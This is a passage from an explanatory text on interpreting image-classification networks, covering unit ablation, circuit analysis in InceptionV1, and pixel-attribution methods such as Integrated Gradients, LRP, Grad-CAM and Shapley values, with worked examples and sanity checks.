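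Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied by measuring the loss of accuracy in each class separately. One unit in an AlexNet scene classifier responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. A loss of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 23/365, or 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. More than half the units in the last convolutional layer each lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points when removed, though none lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

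Both results can hold in the same network. In a hypothetical classifier with 100 classes, removing unit A might lower accuracy by 40 points on one class and leave the others unchanged, while removing unit B lowers it by 1 point on every class. Removing the unselective unit, B, then reduces overall accuracy more (1 point versus 0.4), but removing A does more harm to the worst-hit class (40 points versus 1). Zhou and colleagues found that the more selective a unit was, the less its removal tended to hurt overall accuracy and the more it hurt the worst-hit class.

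Picking the worst-hit of 365 classes exaggerates the damage somewhat, because the network will misclassify a few more photographs in some classes by chance. But the researchers also removed random directions, using the same kind of rotation as in the experiment on Network Dissection, and this control has the same bias. Removing single units still damaged particular classes more than removing random directions did. The difference in overall accuracy was tiny.

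Another of their experiments tested whether a unit's label helps predict what the unit is used for. They trained five copies of the AlexNet from different random starting points. On three copies, they fitted a simple model that predicts, from a unit's IoU with every Broden concept, which class loses the most accuracy when that unit is removed. On the other two copies, the model picked the right class out of 365 for 39% of units. Labels therefore do help predict a unit's use, but an auditor who relied on them instead of running the ablation would be wrong about most units.

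Ablation can show whether a trained network uses its selective units, but not whether it needed to learn them. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reviews a study in which Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training. Networks did not need selective units to perform well, and in some cases learning them impaired performance. Meta AI (2020) concluded that if networks without "cat neurons" recognise cats equally well, researchers should not try to understand networks by focusing on cat neurons.

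Although some networks work without selective units, a network that has them may still depend on them. The study is a good reason not to treat selective units as the general explanation for why networks work, but Zhou and colleagues' ablation is what shows whether a given network depends on its bed unit.

Morcos and colleagues had warned that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as fur or snow. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites an experiment by Ukita on one such feature, the orientation of lines. Removing units that were highly selective for orientation hurt classification more than removing units with little selectivity for it.

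### Odd states and backup units

Setting a unit to zero may create a combination of activations that never occurred in training, even though zero is an ordinary value for many units. For example, a curve unit examined in *Curve Detectors* (2020) is above zero in only 11% of cases. But if the snow unit is set to zero while the units for white, smooth and sloping things are all strongly active, the later layers may receive a combination that is new to the network. Some of the damage could then come from that combination rather than from the missing information about snow.

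One alternative is to fix the unit at its average activation. Morcos and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 networks and found that it did more damage than setting the unit to zero. The average can be less typical of the unit than zero is. For example, a unit that outputs 0 nine times out of ten and 10 the rest of the time has an average of 1, which it never produces. Another option is to insert the unit's map from a different photograph, one without snow. The values are then realistic, but their combination with the other units' values may not be. If all three replacements cause a similar loss, the loss probably isn't due to the choice of replacement.

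Testing units one at a time can miss the importance of units that back each other up. Suppose two units both detect snow and the next layer uses whichever output is larger. Removing either one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter, but removing both removes the network's information about snow.

Training can make such backups common. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of their network with dropout, which turned off a random half of the units in the last convolutional layer at each training step. Removing a single unit from that layer then reduced accuracy on any class much less, because the information was spread over many units. Fewer units in the layer matched a concept, and single units in the layer before became more important than without dropout. *Selectivity considered harmful* attributes some of the conflicting results on selective units to this kind of redundancy, and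 notes that experiments that removed many units together had found selectivity to be mildly useful.

Bau and colleagues' experiment on sets of units deals with part of this problem. Accuracy at recognising ski resorts fell to 53.5% when the top 20 units were removed, so the other 492 did not contain a full backup. However, they ranked the units by removing them one at a time, so two interchangeable units could both rank near the bottom. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by choosing each unit to remove after the earlier ones were gone. Removing five units this way lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

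A large loss in performance after zeroing a unit may therefore be partly due to damage from the zeroing itself, while a small loss may occur because other parts of the network compensated.

### Is it the snow that matters?

If the snow unit passes all these tests, the network clearly uses it, but may not use it to detect snow. Ablation removes everything the unit contributes, including its response to things other than snow. If the unit also responds to overcast skies, and these are common in images of ski resorts, losing that response could account for much of the drop in accuracy.

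An attack on the VGG-16 classifier shows that the snow unit's activity can fall while snow remains plainly visible in the image. Bau and colleagues took a photograph that the network correctly classified as a ski resort and changed its pixels too slightly for people to notice. The network then classified it as a bedroom. The activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units had fallen, and units for beds, heads and sofas had become active in places where there were no such things. Over 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those that the ablations had identified as important for the original class and the new one. The network's classification therefore changed with its units' activity, even though the visible scene stayed the same. But the attack changed many units at once, and it does not show what drives the snow unit in an ordinary photograph.

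Settling that requires an experiment on the input. One would edit each of a large set of ski-resort photographs in two ways. The first edit replaces the snow with something equally white, bright and smooth, such as salt, and keeps the slope. The second keeps the snow but gives it the dull blue of dusk. If snow is what matters, the first edit should lower both the unit's activation and the score for "ski resort", and the second should lower neither. If whiteness is what matters, the results should be reversed.

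This still would not show that the drop in the unit's activation caused the drop in the score. To test that, we could run the salt photograph through the network again, replacing the snow unit's map with the one from the original photograph. Suppose the score is 12 for the original, 7 for the salt version and 11 for the salt version with the copied map. The edit lowered the score by 5 points and restoring one unit recovered 4 of them, so most of the effect of snow on the score passes through this unit.

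Ji and colleagues do something like the first half of this experiment when they generate pictures from a label and check whether the unit responds. Their test measures only the unit's response, so it does not connect the concept to the network's answer.

*Curve Detectors* thoroughly tests how one unit, 3b:379 in InceptionV1, responds to different inputs. Many of the photographs that activate it most show clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and images with no curve. The groups corresponded well to different levels of activation. The strongest activations were nearly always for curves, but they were rare. When the researchers weighted each activation level by its contribution to the unit's average output, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%.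 They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, partly because they looked more closely and found faint curves in many images that Cammarata had put in the other groups.

The drawn stimuli are better evidence, because a drawing can show a curve without the object it belongs to, such as a clock. Simple drawings of curves activated the unit by up to 24 standard deviations more than the average image did. Changing their colour or brightness made little difference, but rotating them away from the angle that activated the unit most stopped it from activating. Sharp corners activated it more as the researchers rounded them off. The tests also exposed a weakness, since barely visible changes in a curve's angle or radius could change the activation by several standard deviations.

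### Reading the steps from the weights

Ablation shows that a unit matters, but not how earlier units produce its activation or how later units use it. Researchers study circuits to find this out. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define a circuit as a set of closely connected features and the weights between them, and argue that people can read the steps of a computation directly from those weights.

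Their simplest case is a car detector in a middle layer of InceptionV1. The weights that connect two units in neighbouring layers form a small grid, with one weight for each relative position. For the car unit, the weights from window detectors are positive in the upper part of the grid, and those from wheel detectors are positive in the lower part. In a simplified version with outputs of 0 or 1, the unit might compute

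max(0, window above + wheel below − 1).

A car gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A house gives 0 because it has windows but no wheels, and a car lying on its roof gives 0 because its parts are in the wrong places. This account describes the steps of the unit's computation, and it allows predictions that a label does not. For instance, swapping the upper and lower weights should make the unit respond to overturned cars. Olah and colleagues consider it the main scientific advantage of circuits that anyone who understands one should be able to predict what happens when its weights change.

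Cammarata later took a different view of what the next layer does with the car signal in this circuit, but not of how the network assembles that signal from windows and wheels.

A longer circuit, spanning four layers, detects dog heads. It has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, which inhibit each other and then join in units that respond to a head facing either way. Olah (2020) reports in his talk slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, that the network misclassified animals facing right after the detector for a right-facing head and neck was removed. This is more specific than a drop in accuracy for a class, because the circuit can be used to predict which pictures of an animal the network should misclassify.

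### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

The curve detectors are the most thoroughly studied circuit in a vision network. Ten units in layer 3b each respond to curves at a different angle. They get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in the layer before. The positive weights between an early curve detector and a later one with the same orientation themselves form a curve, so the later unit's activation rises when the early unit detects a piece of curve running in the right direction at any point along it. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points. This pattern rotates with the later unit's preferred angle, so the same description applies to all ten. Later units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take the curve detectors as input, as one would expect if they really signal curves.

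To check that they had understood the circuit, the researchers rebuilt it. According to Olah's slides, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, with no training. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then presented the same drawn curves to the artificial units and the original ones. The artificial units' activations approximated the originals' over a range of radii and angles, but the artificial units did not match the originals' tolerance of different colours and textures.

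The copy's success is stronger evidence for the researchers' account than a good label or a successful ablation, because a mistaken account of the steps would probably have produced units that failed to detect curves. It shows that the steps they described are enough to do most of what the original units do with simple drawings. It is weaker evidence that the original units do nothing else. Olah and colleagues say they do not understand the role of many smaller weights in the circuit, and some of these may produce the tolerance that the copy lacks.

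The comparison also measures the units' responses, not the accuracy of InceptionV1 with the artificial units in place of the originals. Even if the responses matched closely on drawings, the network might be inaccurate after the swap, because its later layers were trained with units that also work on images with fur, shadows and coloured backgrounds.

Curve detection happens early in the network, several layers before any class score. In 2020 Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, covering about 80% of the early layers. That is impressive for work done largely by hand, but it doesn't fully explain how the network labels even one photograph.

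### Deciding what belongs to a circuit

Reading weights by hand is slow, so other researchers use an algorithm to find the circuit. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) removes as many connections as possible while preserving the responses of one chosen unit. One unit it examines responds to both terriers and metal cylinders. The researchers pruned the network once to preserve the unit's responses to dogs and once to preserve its responses to metal, and got two separable circuits. As a control, they split the same images into two random halves, and the two resulting circuits were nearly identical. The unit therefore seems to have two sources of input, which is better evidence that it is polysemantic than the lack of a single word for terriers and metal cylinders.

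*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers and found curve features missing from the earlier list of ten units. These features do not correspond to any single unit. The autoencoders also found interpretable features that previously unexplained units contribute to.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) questions whether a list of detectors is the right description. The ten units leave gaps between their preferred angles. The autoencoder features fill most of these gaps, but each covers only a narrow range of angles. The paper's own method groups several directions into a block, and a single block covers every angle continuously. On this account, the layer represents the angle of a curve as one continuous quantity, and each unit captures only part of it. The hand-made copy is compatible with both descriptions, since ten units with overlapping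 ranges can encode a continuous angle. But ablating just one of the ten might have little effect, because its neighbours would still provide a good estimate of the angle.

A proposed circuit can depend heavily on features outside it. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested a circuit in a vision transformer by keeping only its features and ablating everything else. The circuit alone did no better than a random set of features of the same size, and both gave an output close to that of a fully ablated network. The researchers then restored other features, starting with the most active. Restoring 3% of them recovered about half of the original output by the study's measure, and restoring 4% recovered 98%. When they used the random set instead of the circuit, the output did not recover no matter how many other features they restored.

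The circuit is therefore necessary in these conditions but not sufficient, unlike the 20 ski-resort units, which retained most of the accuracy on their class without the rest of their layer. The features restored between 3% and 4% might carry information that the description of the circuit omits, or they might only return later layers to their normal range of values, which zeroing a snow unit can also disrupt. One way to tell would be to restore those features with values from an unrelated image. If the output still recovered, their specific content would not matter.

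## Assigning a decision to pixels

Attribution methods begin with one photograph and one class score, not with a unit as ablations and circuits do. They give every pixel or region a number for its contribution to that score, and heatmaps display these numbers.

In the formulas below, x is the image, xᵢ the value of one pixel, f(x) the class score, and Rᵢ the number a method assigns to that pixel. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "contribution", and each formula amounts to a different one.

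### Gradients

The simplest method looks at how fast the score changes when a pixel changes slightly. Montavon and colleagues call it sensitivity analysis and write it as the squared gradient:

Rᵢ = (∂f/∂xᵢ)².

In the earlier example, the score is twice the ReLU output of a filter with weights 1, 0 and −1. For the pixels 9, 9 and 2, the score is 14 and the gradients are 2, 0 and −2, so the squared gradients are 4, 0 and 4. The two outer pixels are rated equally important because a small change to either has an equally large effect on the score. But the squared gradients add up to 8, not 14, and squaring removes the signs that show one pixel raised the score while the other lowered it. For a network that detects cars, squared gradients would show how sensitive the car score is to each pixel, not how much each pixel contributed to it.

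One alternative is to multiply the gradient by the pixel's value:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ.

This gives 18, 0 and −4, which add up to 14. The total always matches the score in ReLU networks without bias constants, because doubling every pixel doubles the score. Most real networks have biases, which can make gradient times input jump abruptly. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a unit that outputs max(0, x − 10). At x = 9.9, gradient times input is 0. At x = 10.1, it is 10.1, but the unit's output is only 0.1, and the bias accounts for the difference of −10.

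Gradients in deep networks are noisy. Samek and colleagues ran VGG-16 on successive frames of a video of a weightlifter and found that the gradient changed much faster than the score for "barbell". SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradients of many copies of the image, each with small random changes.

Guided backpropagation gets cleaner pictures by changing how the gradient is computed. Computing a gradient means passing a signal backwards through the network. Normally, a ReLU passes the signal back only if its own input was positive for the given image. Guided backpropagation also blocks the signal wherever the signal itself is negative. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that it can therefore fail to highlight pixels that lower the score.

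### Integrated Gradients

A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the image. If a pattern is so clear that making it slightly fainter has no effect, its gradient is zero, even if the score would collapse without it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore compare the photograph with a baseline x′, usually a black image. Their method, Integrated Gradients, fades from the baseline to the photograph, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in the pixel:

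Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

With a black baseline, α = 0.3 gives the photograph at 30% of its brightness. In practice, a program averages the gradients at 20 to 300 values of α.

Suppose an image has a single pixel with value x, and its score is 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The score rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat, so the gradient at x = 2 is 0. Between x = 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages ½. Integrated Gradients multiplies this average by the change in x, giving 2 × ½ = 1, the full rise in the score.

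With many pixels, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the method divides the difference between two outputs among the pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The attributions were concentrated on a few apparent lesions, positive around the edge and negative inside, and the researchers inferred that the network focuses on the lesions' boundaries. The attributions only locate the pixels, so this inference is a plausible hypothesis that one could test by blurring the edges of the lesions and leaving their centres alone.

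### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the other end of the network. Their method, LRP, divides the class score among the values in the layer below, then divides each of those shares among the values in the next layer down, until it reaches the pixels. Let Rₖ be the relevance of a value k, and Rᵢ←ₖ the part of it that goes to a value i in the layer below. The conservation rule requires that nothing is gained or lost:

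Σᵢ Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ and Rᵢ = Σₖ Rᵢ←ₖ.

The relevances in every layer then add up to f(x). The basic propagation rule divides Rₖ in proportion to what each lower value contributed:

Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ,

where aᵢ is the activation and wᵢₖ the weight between i and k. Suppose Rₖ is 12 and three lower values contribute 4, 3 and −1, which add up to 6. They receive 8, 6 and −2.

Bach and colleagues warn that conservation alone guarantees neither a unique nor a meaningful result. Suppose two features contribute 5 and −2 to a score of 3. Dividing the 3 in proportion to the contributions' absolute values gives shares of about 2.1 and 0.9. The shares still add up to 3, but the feature that lowered the score now appears to have raised it.

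The basic rule becomes unstable when the contributions nearly cancel out, because it then divides by a number close to zero. One variant adds a small constant to the denominator. Another, LRP-γ, gives extra weight to positive contributions by replacing each weight w with w + γ · max(0, w). With γ = 1, the contributions 4, 3 and −1 count as 8, 6 and −1, and the 12 splits into about 7.4, 5.5 and −0.9. People often use different rules in different layers. Samek and colleagues observed that LRP tends to produce fewer negative scores than Integrated Gradients. With LRP-γ, a heatmap may show little evidence against the class partly because the rule gives positive contributions more weight.

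In a ReLU network without biases, applying LRP's basic rule in every layer gives exactly the gradient times the input. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the same result, because the gradient of such a network stays constant as the image fades to black. The three methods therefore differ on real networks because of biases, special rules and smoothing. LRP was also faster in Samek and colleagues' comparison on VGG-16, producing 204 explanations per second against 5.8 for a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients.

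Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT also works backwards through the network, but it divides up the difference between the output and its baseline value. At a ReLU, it replaces the gradient with the change in output divided by the change in input. For max(0, x − 10) at x = 10.1 with a baseline of 0, this ratio is 0.1/10.1. Multiplying it by the change in x gives 0.1, the unit's actual output, so the attribution no longer jumps at x = 10.

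### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* (2016) stops at the last convolutional layer instead of going all the way back to the pixels:

1. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every value in every activation map.
2. For each unit k, average these gradients over all positions. The average, αₖ, is the unit's weight.
3. Add up the activation maps Aₖ using these weights, and replace negative totals with zero:

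   L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ).

4. Enlarge the result to the size of the photograph.

The heatmap is bright where units that favour the class are active. VGG-16's maps are 14 by 14, so the heatmap has only 196 values, each for an area of 16 by 16 pixels. Setting negative totals to zero keeps other objects from being highlighted, but also removes the evidence against the class.

Grad-CAM can highlight the wrong position because it averages each unit's gradients across positions. Suppose a layer has one unit and two positions, with activations of 4 and 1 and gradients of −1 and 3. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM gives 4 to the first position and 1 to the second. But the first position's gradient is negative, so more activation there would lower the score. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes multiplying each activation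 by its own gradient, which gives −4 and 3.

This kind of error can occur in VGG-16, whose fully connected layers have separate weights for each position. Snow at the bottom of a photograph could count toward "ski resort" while snow at the top counts against it. In networks that average each map before a final weighted sum, a unit's gradient is the same at every position, so the two methods agree.

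### Removing parts of the image

Occlusion needs no gradients. It covers a patch p of the image, usually with grey or black, and measures how much the score falls:

Rₚ = f(x) − f(x with p covered).

Samek and colleagues moved a 32-by-32-pixel patch 16 pixels at a time, which takes 169 runs of the network for a standard photograph. The resulting heatmap is coarse, and the method was the slowest of the three they timed, at 2.4 explanations per second on VGG-16.

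LIME covers many regions at once. It divides the photograph into d regions and makes many copies, each with a random selection of regions covered. Let zᵢ be 1 if region i is visible in a copy and 0 if it is covered. LIME then looks for a simple weighted sum,

g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ,

that imitates the network's scores on these copies. It chooses the numbers φ that minimise

Σ_z π(z) · [f(x_z) − g(z)]²,

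usually with a penalty for using many regions. Here x_z is the copy with the regions in z visible, and π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The region's score is φᵢ.

Shapley values come from a 1953 method for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the regions, and v(S) is the network's score when only the regions in S are visible. Imagine uncovering the regions one at a time in random order. Region i's Shapley value is the average change in the score when it appears:

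φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the regions in S appear before i. With 20 regions there are over a million combinations, so programs usually sample them. KernelSHAP estimates the Shapley values from such a sample using LIME's regression. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the theory behind these methods, explains that LIME's scores equal the Shapley values if the regression covers every combination, uses a particular choice of π(z), and has no penalty.

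### Two tiny networks

Suppose a network's score for "ski resort" depends on only two features. Let x₁ measure how clearly the photograph shows snow and x₂ how clearly it shows a chalet, each from 0 to 1. Consider two such networks:

- AND: max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which needs both features
- OR: min(1, x₁ + x₂), which needs only one

For a photograph that clearly shows both, (1, 1), both networks output 1. For the baseline (0, 0), both output 0.

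At (1, 1), making the snow slightly fainter lowers AND's score at the same rate, so its gradient is (1, 1). OR's score is already at its maximum and doesn't change, so its gradient is (0, 0). Squaring the gradients or multiplying them by the inputs leaves these values unchanged. Occlusion also gives AND (1, 1), because removing either feature lowers its score from 1 to 0, and OR (0, 0), because the remaining feature is enough. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network like OR to show that both gradients and occlusion can miss features that have saturated the output.

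Integrated Gradients follows the points (α, α). AND's score stays at 0 until α = ½ and then rises, with a gradient of 1 for each feature. OR's score rises with the same gradient until α = ½ and then stays flat, so the average gradient is ½ for each feature in both networks.

A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the features can be added one at a time. In AND, the first feature added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, while in OR these values are swapped. Each feature comes first in one of the two possible orders, so its Shapley value is ½ in both networks.

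| Method | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Occlusion | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Shapley values | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

LIME can produce either result, depending on how it weights the four combinations of visible and covered features. With equal weights, its scores are (0.5, 0.5) for both networks. As the weight of the combination with both features covered approaches zero, the scores approach those of occlusion. A reader of the heatmap would rarely see these weights.

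None of these methods is wrong. Occlusion is suited to testing whether the label would stay the same if the chalet were removed, and it correctly distinguishes the two networks. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are better for dividing the rise from 0 to 1 between the features, because occlusion's values add up to 2 for AND and 0 for OR instead of 1.

Disagreements like this are common in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey argue that we can learn about the network from a disagreement only if the methods use the same baseline, remove features in the same way, and so on.

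Agreement between methods is more worrying than disagreement, because Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can both give the same scores to two networks that behave in opposite ways when one feature is missing. On a heatmap, the snow and the chalet would be equally bright for both networks, so nobody could tell from it whether the label depends on having both.

Running the networks on a photograph with snow and no chalet would settle the matter, because AND outputs 0 and OR outputs 1. One can also compute a score for the pair of features:

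f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0).

This score is 1 for AND, where both features are required, and −1 for OR, where either feature is enough. Sarpong and Commey describe several methods that assign such scores to pairs of features. These scores are hard to display, because the 196 areas of a Grad-CAM heatmap would form 19,110 pairs.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at the point (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). Along the straight path from the baseline, x₁ is always smaller, so Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit, (1, 0). The Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5), because the output stays at 0 until both features are present. The researchers consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

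### What the axioms guarantee

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a real network, so it is hard to tell whether a strange heatmap is due to the network or the method. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore proposed judging methods by axioms, or properties that any good method should have. Three of them come up often:

- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).
- Sensitivity: if the image and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a score other than zero.
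- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions.

Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values satisfy all three. Gradients fail sensitivity, as in the example of the single pixel at x = 2. DeepLIFT and LRP fail implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two networks:

- max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))
- max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

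Both versions give the same output for every input, including 1 at (3, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule give (1.5, −0.5) for the first version and (2, −1) for the second, while Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. One of Sarpong and Commey's tables lists DeepLIFT and the standard LRP rules as implementation-invariant, but the example supports another of their tables, which lists them as only conditionally invariant.

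Completeness fixes only the total of the attribution scores, which a method can divide among 50,000 pixels in any number of ways. An individual score also need not equal the drop in output from removing that part of the input. The chalet scores 0.5, but removing it would lower the output by 1 in AND and leave it unchanged in OR. Sarpong and Commey list treating a score as the effect of removal among the common mistakes in applied papers.

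Sensitivity, as stated, applies only when the image and the baseline differ in a single feature. A photograph differs from a black image in nearly every pixel, so the axiom places almost no direct constraint on an ordinary heatmap.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) defends implementation invariance by arguing that, without it, attributions could carry information about a network's architecture. That is a good reason if one wants to explain a network's behaviour. But a method that satisfies the axiom cannot distinguish between networks that reach the same outputs by different steps, like the earlier pair, where one responds to a logo's lettering and the other to its colour. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed interactions between features or the logic that the network uses.

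Proofs that only one method satisfies a set of axioms also depend on which methods are considered. The proof for Integrated Gradients uses another axiom, linearity. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) illustrates linearity with networks that vote, where the group's attributions should be the weighted sum of its members' attributions. Among methods that follow a single path from baseline to image, Integrated Gradients is the only one that always treats interchangeable features alike. If methods that average over several paths are included, Shapley values qualify as well.

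Sarpong and Commey also cite a result by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method can satisfy completeness, linearity and a certain faithfulness requirement together. They conclude that every attribution method rests on assumptions, and sort these into five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, which baseline to use, which path to follow from it, how to perturb the image, and what quantity to pass back through the layers. They propose a checklist for researchers to report these choices along with the heatmap. Readers would then know what the heatmap measures, though reporting the choices would not make it correct.

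### Choosing a baseline

Changing the baseline can separate AND from OR. If the baseline is (1, 0), a photograph with snow but no chalet, AND's score rises from 0 to 1 as the chalet appears, so Integrated Gradients gives (0, 1). OR's score stays at 1, so the attribution is (0, 0). This baseline isolates what the chalet adds when there is already snow, whereas the original baseline had neither. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking what to measure differences against.

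For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no recognisable content, such as a black image. But Integrated Gradients multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the input and the baseline, so a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, even if the network identifies a black dog by its coat. A white baseline would likewise give zero attribution to pure white snow.

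Sarpong and Commey call the black baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average image. According to their summary of work by Sturmfels and colleagues, switching from a black to an average baseline can reverse the sign of most features' attributions. Their advice avoids the problem with black pixels, but a blurred ski slope is still a large white area. If the network relies on such areas, comparing the slope with its blurred version will give it too little credit. Averaging over many baselines taken from the training images makes the result less dependent on any one of them, but some of those images may also show ski resorts.

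### Covered regions are unusual inputs

Photographs in a training set rarely contain black or grey rectangles, so part of any fall in the score may come from the unusual input and not from the missing information. The same problem arises when a unit is set to zero. The Integrated Gradients path also includes unusual images, such as a ski slope at 5% of its normal brightness.

One remedy, filling the gap with realistic content such as an image generator's output, can give misleading results when features occur together. Suppose a network scores a photograph 1 if it contains a travel agency's logo and 0 otherwise, whether or not it shows a ski slope. Half of the training photographs contain both the logo and a slope, and half contain neither. If someone covers the logo and the generator fills the gap based on the visible slope, it will restore the logo. The score doesn't change, so occlusion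 gives the logo an attribution of 0.

Shapley values with the same kind of filling also wrongly give the slope as much credit as the logo, although the network ignores the slope. The average score is ½ when nothing is visible and 1 when at least one feature is visible, so each feature gets ¼. With a simple black cover, the logo gets 1 and the slope gets 0, which is correct.

Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute over this choice. Janzing and colleagues recommend replacing features independently of the rest of the input in almost all cases, while Aas and colleagues object that this tests a model on inputs that never occur. The logo example supports independent replacement for finding out what a network relies on, but this method creates unusual images whose effects have to be accounted for.

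Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, try to correct for those effects. One of their networks, a vision transformer, correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, its answer changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Over many scans, blacking out regions shifted the answers towards "healthy" even when the researchers avoided the central areas most likely to contain a tumour.

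They measure this missingness bias by comparing how often the network chooses each class on covered and uncovered images. If p is a class's share of the answers on the uncovered images and q its share on the covered ones, the bias is

Σ q · log(q/p),

added up over all classes. Suppose a network calls half of the uncovered scans healthy, but 90% of the covered ones. With natural logarithms, the bias is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Without any shift it would be 0.

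The correction, called MCal, leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its class scores z to Wz + b. The researchers fit W and b so that the adjusted prediction for a covered image matches the network's original prediction for the uncovered one. They recommend separate corrections for different amounts of covering.

On one of three collections of medical images, the bias fell from 0.170 to 0.009. Covering regions with the average colour instead of black reduced it only to 0.097. Retraining the network on covered images, which takes much more computation, worked better than MCal on brain scans but worse on several other data sets. With MCal, LIME and Shapley value explanations of the brain scans were also better at identifying regions sufficient to preserve the network's confidence.

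MCal gets harder to fit as the number of classes grows. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, W and b would contain about a million numbers. The bias measure depends only on overall class frequencies, so a network that guessed at random in the right proportions would have no measured bias.

A more basic concern is that the correction may hide some of the real effect of losing the tumour along with the artificial effect of the squares. Its training examples include scans in which the black squares cover the tumour, and the target for these is still the original answer, "tumour". The correction takes only the class scores as input, so it can't distinguish a square over the tumour from one over empty background. The heatmap therefore explains the corrected network, and how well it also describes the original one remains to be tested.

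## Whether a heatmap reflects the trained network

An attribution formula can guarantee properties of its scores, such as their total, and still give almost the same heatmap for an untrained network as for a trained one. An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no network at all. Yet when it outlines a bird in a photograph, anyone who knows that a network answered "bird" could mistake the outline for an explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some widely used attribution methods produced heatmaps strikingly similar to an edge detector's output, and proposed two tests that an edge detector would fail.

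### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test replaces the learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time, from the layer nearest the class scores towards the pixels, until no learned weights remain. Researchers recompute the heatmap after each reset and compare it with the one from the trained network. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 steps to Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothes. In a variant, they reset a single layer and left the others as trained. If a heatmap hardly changes, it cannot help anyone find faults in what the network has learned.

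In the second test, the researchers broke the link between images and labels by shuffling the training labels, then trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images. They compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They point out that if a heatmap for a CT scan stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it explains nothing about how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

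They measured the similarity between two heatmaps in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which compare the order of the pixels from lowest to highest score, one using signed scores and the other absolute values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the averages, variation and pattern of small patches. The fourth measure compares the directions of edges.

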